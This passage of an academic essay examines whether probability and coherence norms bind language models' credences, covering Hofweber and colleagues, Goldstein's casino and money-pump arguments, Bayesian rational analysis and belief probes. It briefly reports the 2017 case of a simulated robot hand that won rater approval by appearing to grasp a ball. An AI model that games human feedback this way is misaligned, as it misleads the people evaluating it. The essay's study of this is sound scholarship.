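In their conclusion, Hofweber and colleagues count models fine-tuned with human feedback as fine-tuned for truthfulness, but human feedback does not always reward truth. A developer could ask raters to reward only politeness, and even raters who care about truth can reward only what they believe is true. In an example Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters approved because they thought it was holding the ball.

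Hofweber and colleagues mention this problem and compare it with the old question of whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how the world appears. The problem also affects coherence in particular, because the accuracy theorem assumes that exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" has the value 1, and approval needn't work like that. If 60 per cent of raters approve of "yes" as an answer about rain, and 60 per cent approve of it as an answer about dry weather, then 0.6 for each matches the approval best. A model whose standard is approval is therefore in the same position as the model that predicts opinionated authors.

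*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) would close the gap by treating truth, for language models, as consensus among speakers, partly because the models have no sense organs. In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) describe how social feedback helped to produce what counted as truth in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human ratings. That may accurately describe how such a model came to give its answers, but it doesn't follow that agreement makes the answers true, since whether the ball is in the robot's hand doesn't depend on whether the raters agree that it is.

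*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) takes the opposite position, claiming that no amount of reward can give a transformer the capacity to track truth, because the architecture is sensitive only to patterns in text. This is hard to reconcile with the effects of fine-tuning. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3, leading models in early 2024, were more truthful than their base models after being fine-tuned for truthfulness. Developers can also use a program instead of a rater's opinion to decide which answers to reward, for example by checking the solution to an equation or scoring a forecast against the next day's weather. Hofweber and colleagues' argument is much stronger for models trained this way than for models tuned to please raters.

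### Whether a function is enough

Suppose a manufacturer builds a weather station with two dials, one for the chance of rain and one for the chance of a dry day. One morning both dials read 0.6. The dials represent the weather, their maker meant them to be accurate, and other settings would be closer to the truth whether or not it rains. The station needs repair, but nobody would call it irrational. So coherence norms can't bind a state just because it represents the world and has truth as its standard. Hofweber and colleagues admit that it is unclear what gives a state this standard, but the weather station suggests that some further condition is needed.

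An aim can come from outside and still be one's own. If people's beliefs aim at truth, evolution and upbringing presumably had a lot to do with that, and we don't excuse anyone's contradictions on those grounds. So the fact that the station's purpose belongs to its maker doesn't show that the missing condition is independence.

The effects of the states seem more important. The dials affect nothing else in the station, whereas a woman's confidence in rain affects whether she takes an umbrella, what she tells her friends and whether she expects the river to rise. Hofweber and colleagues are interested in rationality where a system's representations explain its intelligent behaviour, as distinct from a thinner sense in which "rational" only means that a system works as it should. A fine-tuned model's incoherence looks like a fault in its thinking if its credences guide its other answers and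 choices. But if its probability of "yes" affects only that one answer, the model is more like the weather station. Hofweber and colleagues assume a suitable causal connection between a model's beliefs and the text it produces, and the claim that coherence norms bind the model depends heavily on that assumption.

### Evidence and updating

Hofweber and colleagues don't think conditionalisation applies to present language models, because they find it unclear what a model's evidence would be. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its weights, but this alters the model from outside, and the model isn't responding to a reason. The axioms still apply to the resulting beliefs. If an edited model gives Lisbon as the location of a company's head office but still gives Germany as the country, its beliefs are incoherent, however they came about.

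This seems right about edits to the weights, but text in the context is different. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence both from perception and from what others tell them, and someone who types that the barometer has fallen has told the model something. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* treats text in the context as evidence and tests models from five families that have had only pretraining. The larger and more capable models' credences fitted Bayes' theorem better. On Hofweber and colleagues' account these models are arational, so if the result holds up, the norm would describe the larger and more capable models more closely without binding them.

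*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models often changed their forecasts inconsistently or too little, and concluded that they treat new information as retrieved context and not as evidence. But information can still be evidence for someone who responds to it too little, as a stubborn person does.

There is another reason to doubt that conditionalisation can be set aside while the axioms apply. Suppose that, with no evidence in its context, a model has the barometer forecaster's prior, which calls for a credence of 0.8 in rain after a fall, but its credence in rain is 0.6 when its context reports a fall. The model's weights determine that 0.6, and its response to every other report, before anyone types a report. They work much like a forecaster's plan for what to believe in the morning, and the accuracy argument for conditionalisation is about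 plans. If accuracy gives a norm for the model's credences at one time, it is hard to see why it wouldn't give one for this plan.

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a fixed pattern of responses isn't a plan, because the model never adopted it. But the model never adopted its credences either, and they think the axioms apply to those. They could also insist that updating must be an inference the model itself carries out. What that would take is an open question. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* argues that research on models that write out their reasoning has made little attempt to distinguish rational inference from other ways of reaching a decision. Conditionalisation doesn't require any particular process, though, so this criticism matters much more for whether the model is reasoning than for whether its credences are the right ones.

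### A conflict of norms

Suppose researchers find credences of 0.6 and 0.6 in a model that developers pretrained on incoherent text and then fine-tuned for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues say that the result is hard to interpret. The model may be failing to meet the coherence norm, or it may be meeting the requirement to model its text. They don't think human beliefs face a conflict like this. (Human coherence norms may have conflicts of their own. Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, argues that the requirement to intend what one judges one ought to do can clash with the requirement to stick to one's intentions.)

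To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to know how incoherent the pretraining text was. Nobody can check the whole internet for contradictions, so Hofweber and colleagues propose training new models on partly artificial text. They cite related work by Hase and colleagues in which a model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training data, and take this largely as a sign that rational norms have an effect. It is not obvious why, since a system that only predicted text would also reproduce the incoherence of its data, and Hofweber and colleagues consider such a system arational.

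Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on specially designed artificial text, then trained them further on text the models had generated. During this second stage, the models' degrees of belief gradually became coherent. That is encouraging for anyone who wants coherent models, but it doesn't show that the models were previously at fault. A more informative experiment would be to give two copies of a model the same incoherent pretraining, fine-tune one for truth on a few subjects, and see whether it also became more coherent on other subjects.

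It is also doubtful that both requirements still apply after fine-tuning. Developers who retrain a model for a new purpose can't fault it for failing at the old one. If they have retrained it to give true answers, they may no longer want it to reproduce the contradictions in the text it was first trained on, and that text then only explains where the incoherence came from. Similarly, if the woman with the two uncles believed both of them, we would understand why and still think she should change her mind.

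Evaluators also need to decide when it is useful to call a model irrational. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares them to social scientists who study an unfamiliar culture and have to judge whether strange behaviour is irrational or needs another kind of explanation. It recommends borrowing the social scientists' pragmatic methods, which allow different answers for different purposes. This is sensible advice for explaining behaviour, but it can't settle Hofweber and colleagues' claim, which is about what a model ought to be like.

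### Whether anyone has reason to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues say that coherence norms apply to certain models "just as they apply to us", so the dispute over whether people have reasons to comply with such norms extends to those models. Kolodny (2005) argued in *Why be rational?* that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. Suppose a man wrongly thinks he has conclusive reason to believe that his barometer controls the weather. Rationality seems to require him to believe it. If there were always a reason to do what rationality requires, he would acquire a real reason for this belief just by thinking he had one, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

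John Broome avoided this problem by giving the requirement wide scope, which would let the man drop his view about his reasons instead. Kolodny replied that some rational requirements don't have wide scope. But this particular objection doesn't seem to apply to the probability axioms. A model with credences of 0.80 and 0.30 could lower either one, and the axioms don't give it a reason to hold the 0.80 credence merely because it already does.

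Kolodny's other challenge is to say what reason there could be to be coherent. He thinks the pressure we feel to be rational comes from our beliefs about our reasons, and *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* calls it a myth that anything requires formal coherence as such. A language model might have no beliefs about its reasons, in which case it would lack even the apparent pressure to be rational.

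Hofweber and colleagues do have an answer, because they derive coherence from accuracy and don't treat it as valuable in itself. Moving from 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.75 and 0.25 brings the model closer to the truth in every case. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, suggest that coherence requirements have enough authority if there is necessarily some reason for each response they require, and the accuracy argument comes close to supplying one. But the reason favours particular changes. If the model instead moved to 0.20 and 0.80, it would be perfectly coherent, and if the Danube is longer, its Brier score would go from 0.13 to 1.28. An evaluator who demanded only coherence would have to count this as an improvement. (The Danube is in fact more than twice as long as the Rhine.)

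Stephen Darwall accepts a separate requirement of coherence but denies that it affects what people have reason to do. That would allow Hofweber and colleagues to call a model irrational, but they would have to admit that the charge gives nobody a reason to want the model to be different. In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter rejects the separate requirement and holds that rationality consists entirely in responding correctly to reasons. On this view, incoherence is a sign of a mistake in responding to reasons. If the evidence supports $p$ to degree 0.80, it supports not-$p$ to degree 0.20, so a believer with credences of 0.80 in $p$ and 0.30 in not-$p$ must have misjudged the evidence for at least one of them.

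Kiesewetter's view that rationality is only a matter of responding to reasons makes it hard to claim both that present models have no evidence and that coherence norms bind them. If a model has no evidence to respond to, its incoherence doesn't show that it has responded badly, and no rational norm binds it. If text in the context counts as evidence, the model can respond to it well or badly, and incoherent credences show that it has responded badly. But then conditionalisation, or some other norm for responding to evidence, applies to it too. Hofweber and colleagues want coherence norms to bind models that have no evidence, which is possible only if the accuracy argument works on its own.

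*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests another source for the obligation, one that needs neither evidence nor an aim at truth. On its account, whoever asserts something is also committed to other claims. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't then deny that Paris is in France. Similarly, a model that offers a proof as its answer to one question is obliged to say "yes" when another question asks whether that proof is correct. This fits the television forecaster, whose viewers could complain about her two announcements without knowing what she privately believed. But it works only if the model itself is making the assertions, unlike a recorded announcement at a railway station, where passengers blame the railway if two recordings contradict each other.

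## The view that coherence is only a benchmark

An evaluator could use the probability axioms only to score a language model's answers, without concluding that a model with incoherent answers has reasoned badly. Railway passengers can likewise notice that two recorded announcements contradict each other without thinking that the recordings have reasoned badly. One argument for this view is an attempted proof that a system which answers by choosing likely words can't satisfy the axioms. Another comes from psychology, where researchers often compare people with ideal Bayesian reasoners without claiming that anyone calculates with Bayes' rule.

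### Choosing the likeliest answer

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a model's answers to separate questions about probability are bound to be incoherent. In his example, two propositions, A and B, can't both be true, and the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about their probabilities, each coherent.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
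|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When someone asks how likely A is, the model gives the answer "30%" a probability of 0.4 and the other two answers 0.3 each. If it always outputs its likeliest answer, it will answer 30% for A and, for the same reason, 40% for B. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", so the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 and outputs it instead of "70%". Its three answers are therefore 30%, 40% and 30%, although the axioms require the last to be the sum of the first two.

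Goldstein then imagines a casino that asks the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet paying 100 dollars. If its answers follow the same pattern, it will buy a bet on A for 30 dollars, buy a bet on B for 40 and sell a bet on "A or B" for 30, which leaves it 40 dollars down. It can't recover that money, because if A or B is true, it collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another, and if both are false, no bet pays.

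A person with the same uncertainty would normally average the hypotheses. Her credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 21%. She would have 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The same is not always true of most likely values, so the model, which picks the most likely value for each question separately, can give incoherent answers even though each hypothesis is coherent.

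The same thing can happen with preferences. Goldstein supposes that a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 to each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Between A and B, the rankings that favour A have a total weight of 0.6. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. A model that chose the likeliest answer each time would pay a little to swap B for A, C for B and A for C, and could go round this circle until its money ran out. (The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in majority voting in 1785.)

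### What the proof assumes

Goldstein assumes that the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, or consistent with what the questions mean. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?". In the casino example, the probabilities for all three questions must come from the same weighted hypotheses. Goldstein treats this as a condition of ideal rationality, on the grounds that reasoning that ignores what sentences mean won't reliably lead from true premises to true conclusions.

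The model must also be uncertain enough about the probabilities. If hypothesis 1 had a weight above one half, the model would always give that hypothesis's answer and would be coherent. The other hypotheses must disagree with one another about A and about B but agree about "A or B", so that their weight is split on the first two questions and combined on the third.

Finally, the model must output either its most likely answer or, as chatbots usually do, one drawn at random according to its token probabilities. Random drawing adds to the inconsistency, since the model might give A a probability of 30% in one conversation and 10% in the next.

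Goldstein's argument therefore starts from token probabilities that are already in good order. Hofweber and colleagues read a model's credence from its probabilities for "yes" and "no", and semantic coherence guarantees that credences read in this way fit together. Anyone who can see the token probabilities in the casino example can also calculate 21%, 25% and 46% from them. Someone who can't see them could put each question to a randomly drawing model a few thousand times and average the replies. So the proof concerns single written answers, which are only one of the ways to elicit a credence. (Goldstein doubts that internal probabilities which never lead to coherent choices could be beliefs, but that is a further question.)

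### Ways out of the proof

A developer could train the model to output the average by fine-tuning it on forecasting questions and penalising each number it writes by the squared distance from the truth. If the weights in the table are right, A has a 21 per cent chance of being true, so answering "30%" has an expected penalty of 0.174 and answering "21%" has one of 0.166. Over many such questions, the training should push the model towards writing "21%" every time. Its token probabilities would still be semantically coherent, but nearly all the probability would be on one answer.

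Goldstein considers a model that averages the hypotheses in an earlier layer and is then certain what to answer. He thinks training prevents this because its regularization term, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, discourages extreme predictions. He adds that even without the penalty, a good predictor of text should spread its probability over several answers, because people write different things about how likely an event is.

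The second reply is right about pretraining. If 40% of writers put A at 30%, an ideal predictor gives "30%" a probability of 0.4, whatever the average opinion is. But a developer who fine-tunes a model to forecast no longer rewards it for matching what people write. Goldstein sets fine-tuning aside as irrelevant to his argument, although this reply depends on training that rewards only predicting text.

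The reply about regularization is weaker, since a penalty discourages extreme predictions but doesn't rule them out. Goldstein accepts that if a conversation already puts A at 30% and B at 40%, a very powerful model could treat 70% as the only possible continuation for "A or B". If training can leave a model nearly certain of that sum, there is no obvious reason it couldn't also leave a model nearly certain of an average.

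Another solution is to give up semantic coherence. Goldstein sketches a model that answers some questions first and forces its other answers to agree with them. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B, making "no" its most likely answer to each. Semantic coherence would require a probability of 0.8 for "yes" to "A or B". The model could avoid contradicting itself by lowering that probability to 0.49. But people who accept A also tend to accept "A or B", so about 80 per cent of the replies in its training text would be "yes". The change would therefore raise its average log loss on that question from 0.50 to 0.71. Goldstein concludes that training for accuracy about text works against this solution. He leaves open whether the procedure could work for a whole language.

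The model might also reason before it answers. It could write down the three hypotheses, weigh them and work out the average, and the text in its context would then nearly determine the final number. But it redoes this work in each conversation and may not think of the same hypotheses each time. Suppose it considers all three when asked about A and about B, but only hypotheses 1 and 2, equally weighted, when asked about "A or B". It would answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 50% for "A or B". These answers are still incoherent, but the gap is 4 percentage points instead of 40.

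There is some evidence that reasoning helps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which models chose between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they picked the gamble with the highest expected value almost every time. Without the reasoning, their choices were noisy, and they sometimes ignored the probabilities. This shows that reasoning can get a model to calculate correctly with the numbers it is given, which is easier than arriving at the same numbers in every conversation.

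*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that language models are open to both Dutch books and money pumps, the circular trades in Goldstein's second example. But it concludes that interventions can reduce such violations, and it cites earlier work that found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models. Goldstein could accept all this and say that the errors will shrink but never disappear. But we can't work out from his proof how much incoherence will remain, because that depends on how developers train and use a model.

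Goldstein concedes that his result need not hold within a single conversation, where each new answer can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the model treats its earlier answers as settled. One user asks about A, then B, then "A or B", and gets 30%, 40% and 70%. Another user starts with "A or B" and gets 30%. That rules out hypothesis 1, so the model must answer 10% for A and 20% for B, or the reverse. Each conversation is coherent. But a bookmaker who takes part in both can sell the model a bet on "A or B" for 70 dollars in the first and buy it back for 30 in the second, so the model again loses 40 dollars.

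Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. A conversation might have a coherent point of view even though the underlying model, which takes part in thousands of conversations, has none. He compares the agent of the context to a "resolute" chooser, a person with circular preferences who remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them. The comparison seems fair for a long conversation with a capable model. But researchers who test forecasting models usually ask each question separately, so their results are about the underlying model.

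The proof is sound given its assumptions, but "never" is too strong, because developers can change how a model arrives at its answers. Even the full conclusion wouldn't quite establish that coherence is only a benchmark. If no language model could give coherent answers, the axioms wouldn't describe those answers, but models might still be obliged to satisfy them, unless "ought" implies "can".

### Rational analysis and its critics

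People aren't perfectly coherent either, yet Bayesian models have been popular in psychology for decades. Much of this work uses rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990. The researcher asks what problem people face in some part of life, works out the best solution given their surroundings and perhaps their limited computing power, and compares that solution with what people do. If the two match, the researcher has explained the behaviour as a good adaptation to the problem, without explaining how people produce it.

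In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum studied people's predictions, such as how long a person of a given age will live. Someone who knew nothing about human life spans might reasonably double the age, and predict that an 18-year-old will live to 36 and a 95-year-old to 190. A Bayesian with a realistic prior will predict something close to 80 for the 18-year-old and a few more years for the 95-year-old. If people's answers follow the second pattern, a Bayesian model with that prior describes their answers well. They behave *as if* they were combining a prior with evidence, even if they actually use another method, such as recalling how long their grandparents lived.

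In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much of this research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and ignored the psychological processes and brain mechanisms that produce it. They compared it to behaviourism, an earlier movement that also did without mechanisms. A commentary, *Post hoc rationalism in science*, argued that the problem extended beyond Bayesians to a general tendency to describe human judgements as optimal after the results are in.

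Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody held the extreme position Jones and Love described. They said Bayesian researchers already studied algorithms, representations and neural circuits, and tested rival models against one another. Some researchers did make claims about mechanism, including Gopnik, who proposed in *Probabilistic models as theories of children’s minds* that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn causal models of the world.

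The more general defence relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level describes the procedure the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out the procedure. These explanations don't compete, just as an account of bird flight based on aerodynamics doesn't compete with one based on feathers and muscles. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies this point to theories that explain thought by rules and symbols, which can be useful at the computational level even if the mechanism contains no symbols.

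This answers the complaint about mechanisms well, but not the complaint about explaining things afterwards. A psychologist who may choose the prior after hearing the answer can count almost any forecast as rational. Suppose a man sees three heads in four tosses and gives a 0.4 chance of heads on the next. This was the correct forecast for Mikulik and colleagues' coins with an average chance of heads of 1/6, even though it looks like a mistake. Conditionalisation also requires it if he was certain from the start that the coin's chance of heads was 0.4.

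She can avoid this by fixing the prior and then asking a second question, since his answer can prove her wrong whichever prior she chose. One common prior has an average of 1/6 and makes $(k+1)/(n+6)$ the optimal forecast after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. If she chose that prior, she predicts that after 30 heads in 40 tosses the man will give heads a chance of 31/46, or about 0.67. If she chose the other, she predicts that he will still say 0.4.

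### From people to language models

Griffiths, who co-wrote the reply to Jones and Love, later worked with Ku and colleagues on applying Marr's levels to language models. They recommend Bayesian optimality as a benchmark and think it can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it. When the system departs from the ideal, researchers know there is something to explain at another level. They also warn that a poor answer may reflect how a question is phrased rather than a lack of ability.

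Rational analysis may even suit AI systems better than people. Psychologists have to guess which problems shaped the human mind, but developers write a model's training objective, so researchers can use it to predict the model's behaviour before running any tests. Ku and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which McCoy and others reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common in text, even on tasks where how common the answer is shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29.

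Bayes' rule suggests why. The number 30 appears in ordinary text more than four times as often as 29. Suppose a predictor reads a list of 29 letters and treats the list as supporting 29 one and a half times as strongly as 30. If its prior favours 30 by four to one, the resulting odds are 4 to 1.5 in favour of 30, and it wrongly answers 30. The prediction succeeded whether or not later models count well. An arithmetic benchmark would have recorded the two percentages but given no reason to expect the difference.

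Researchers can also infer a prior from a model's answers. Griffiths and others asked GPT-4 the questions about life spans and found that its answers fitted a bell-shaped prior with an average of about 79 years and a standard deviation of about 9.5. A Bayesian with this prior should predict that an 18-year-old will live to about 78 and a 95-year-old to about 98. Researchers can then test the fitted prior against the model's answers for other ages.

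Bayesian models remain simplifications. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) notes that these models make it easy to test different assumptions about what people already know, but that neural networks handle the complexity of real behaviour better. It favours combining the two.

### What an as-if description predicts

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of an as-if description on neural networks. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of problem. In one, each task was an urn containing several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the network had to predict the next ball drawn. The researchers varied the number of urns used in training and the number of training steps. For most combinations, the network's forecasts were close to those of either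 a memorising Bayesian, who considers only the urns used in training, or a generalising one, who considers every urn the researchers might have used.

Wurgaft and colleagues described each network as a weighted average of the two Bayesians. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising one is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising Bayesian predicts the training data than the generalising one, and the last term measures how much more complicated it is to implement. The weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the first term can become larger, and the network shifts towards memorising. In the earlier example with three training coins, the memorising Bayesian forecasts heads at 0.80 after ten heads in a row, and the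 generalising one at 0.92. An $\eta$ of −1.1 gives memorising a weight of 0.25, so the network should forecast 0.89. When $\eta$ reaches 1.1, the forecast should fall to 0.83.

The researchers fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to part of the data, then predicted the networks' outputs under other conditions as well. On the regression problems, the predictions matched the outputs with an average $R^2$ of 0.97. The formula also implies that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. The networks behaved this way, although the last two observed switches deviated from the predicted curve.

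The as-if description implies that doubling the number of tasks will more than double the wait before the network switches, and it would have been wrong if the wait had merely doubled. A benchmark doesn't give us this prediction. An evaluator who treats the memorising Bayesian as the ideal because it has the lowest loss on the training data can measure how far a network is from it at any time, but can't derive the prediction from that measurement.

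Following *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a critic might say that Wurgaft and colleagues added a preference for simplicity just to make the networks look rational. Some earlier researchers had called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian because it isn't the best one for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that we should ask under what assumptions the learning is Bayesian. That reply isn't enough by itself, since some set of assumptions will fit almost any behaviour. It is convincing because they settled on one set, which then predicted results they hadn't used to fit it.

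Their success has clear limits. Two strategies explained nearly everything in these problems, but are unlikely to explain as much in a general-purpose language model. The analysis also covered only sequences from tasks the networks had trained on, and it used a rough measure of complexity. The forecasts were about symbols, so the results don't show that a model's credences about the weather follow any prior.

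A Bayesian predicting the opinionated authors' replies would give the same two answers of 0.6 as the model, and would change them if a new wording changed what the authors say. The model's answers can therefore fit a Bayesian description of how it predicts text, even though coherence about the weather remains only a benchmark for them.

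## Whether a model must be coherent, and act on its estimates, to have credences

The probability axioms may be only a benchmark for a model's answers about the weather. But some philosophers think a system must be fairly coherent to have credences at all. If they are right, the axioms must at least roughly describe any system that has credences, so they can't be only a benchmark for it.

### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

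We mostly work out what people believe from what they do. When a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, we suppose she expects rain and wants to stay dry, though she might expect sunshine and want shade. We decide between these explanations by watching what else she does and assuming that her beliefs and desires make reasonable sense together. Interpretationists also use this method to explain what beliefs are. In the tradition of Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour better than other hypotheses do. Davidson held that isolated states which didn't fit together wouldn't be beliefs.

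Ramsey and Savage showed that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, we can assign her credences and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, and that only one set of credences works. The strictest interpretationists say that having those credences just is having preferences of this kind. On their view, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no credences, because A would need a higher expected utility than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible.

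This argument implies that any believer roughly satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't show that a believer ought to satisfy them. Suppose a system could have credences in rain and no rain only if the two summed to between 0.8 and 1.2. A model whose credences summed to 1.1 would meet that condition, and we would need another argument to show that the extra 0.1 was a fault.

### Goldstein's doubt

Goldstein uses the argument to question whether language models have beliefs. He expects a model to give incoherent answers like those in his casino example whenever it is unsure enough, which is often, so models may be less coherent than belief requires.

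Goldstein uses a more moderate version of interpretationism rather than the strictest one, because human preferences may sometimes run in circles too. On this version, which he traces to Lewis, a person's credences and utilities are the most natural ones that roughly match her betting. Goldstein therefore asks why a system departs from coherence. He imagines an organism that maximises expected utility 95 per cent of the time and chooses at random the rest of the time. The best theory of this organism is that it more or less maximises expected utility, so it can have beliefs. People can too, because psychologists explain their errors as specific biases that interfere with a general tendency to choose sensibly. But he thinks a language model's errors fit neither pattern, because we can explain all its answers, coherent or not, by saying that the system followed its token probabilities, without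 mentioning beliefs or desires.

This argument seems too quick. Learning that "30%" was a model's most probable answer doesn't do much to explain why the model gave it. We still want to know what made that answer the most probable, and the explanation might be that the model represents the event as unlikely. A complete account of someone's neurons would also explain her behaviour without mentioning beliefs, but few people would conclude that she has none. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, criticise the similar inference that a model doesn't track the truth because training rewards it for predicting text. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth on some subjects.

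Goldstein has a further argument, which would apply even to a model with perfectly coherent token probabilities. Beliefs lead to action only together with desires, so someone who expects rain would leave her umbrella at home if she enjoyed getting wet. He argues that a token probability leads to an output without any desire. Experiments can partly address this objection by keeping the evidence fixed and changing what is at stake.

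### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, because models then did little except produce text and researchers couldn't pay them for accuracy. They proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief, since researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity far more precisely than a person's.

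| Standard | What the representation should do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Roughly obey the probability axioms, and survive rewording | It differs for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
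| Use | Help to determine what the model outputs | Researchers switch it from true to false and the model's answers stay the same |

A representation can meet each standard more or less well, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Coherence therefore has no sharp threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein agree with Davidson that we couldn't interpret a model as representing truth without some coherence, but they don't expect perfect coherence. They leave open whether conditionalisation or any other norm for change over time should be one of the standards.

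Herrmann and Levinstein want several standards because each is easy to satisfy in the wrong way. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original statements.

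Using a probe to test whether a model is coherent risks circularity. In 2022 Burns and others trained a probe without telling it which statements were true, rewarding it largely for giving a statement and its negation probabilities that summed to 1. If the two probabilities from such a probe nearly always sum to 1, that doesn't show that the model has coherent credences, because the training would push the sum towards 1 whether or not the model had any credences.

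A probe's numbers can also be coherent without being about what the model believes. For example, a probe that detected truth in a fictional world where Paris is in Germany would be perfectly coherent, because for every statement, either it or its negation is true in that world. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this kind of alternative that a probe might track, along with "most Westerners believe it". A researcher can reduce the circularity by training a probe only on negations and then testing it on something else, such as whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. But a probe that detected truth in the fiction would pass that test too. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether the probe's numbers are accurate about the actual world and whether the model uses what the probe has found.

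An interpretationist who studies only behaviour can make the same mistake. If she dismisses every answer that doesn't fit on the grounds that it can't express a real belief, she is bound to find the model's beliefs coherent.

### Doubts about the measurements

Keeling and Street think that researchers who say a model is 75 per cent confident generally mean it literally, because many of them want to train honest models. These researchers say that good calibration isn't enough, since a model could achieve it just by imitating a well-calibrated person. They want the model to report its own confidence, which makes sense only if it has some.

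Keeling and Street also take these researchers to mean that credences are internal states that help to cause behaviour, not just numbers that summarise a pattern of choices. This weakens the interpretationist argument. If credences are whatever numbers fit a coherent set of preferences, they are coherent by definition. But if they are internal causes, a model could in principle have one state with a strength of 0.6 for rain and another of 0.6 for no rain, each affecting what it writes. Goldstein replies that even philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations, such as Jerry Fodor, expect them to affect one another roughly as logic requires. That seems right, but this requirement is much looser than the one in Ramsey's mathematics.

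Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but don't think anyone has shown that they do. A probe can often correctly classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity, so the activity carries information about truth, but it need not be a belief. If a model had stronger desires for true statements than for false ones, a probe could use those desires just as well.

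Keeling and Street's third claim is that even if models have credences, present methods may not measure them. A model's written answer is usually a random draw, so researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. But the count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the draws are. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the system squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, so "yes" comes up 94 per cent of the time. At 2, it takes their square roots and rescales them, and "yes" comes up 67 per cent of the time. These frequencies can't all be the model's credence, since its weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but they see no clear reason why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

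They also reject measuring credence by dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent. This ratio ignores replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the proposition, and it isn't clear how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". The ratio can also change when the researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning.

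These doubts count against Goldstein's pessimism as well as against confident claims about what models believe. A model's incoherent answers might come from coherent credences that it expresses badly. One way to test this is to compare what the model reports with what it does.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

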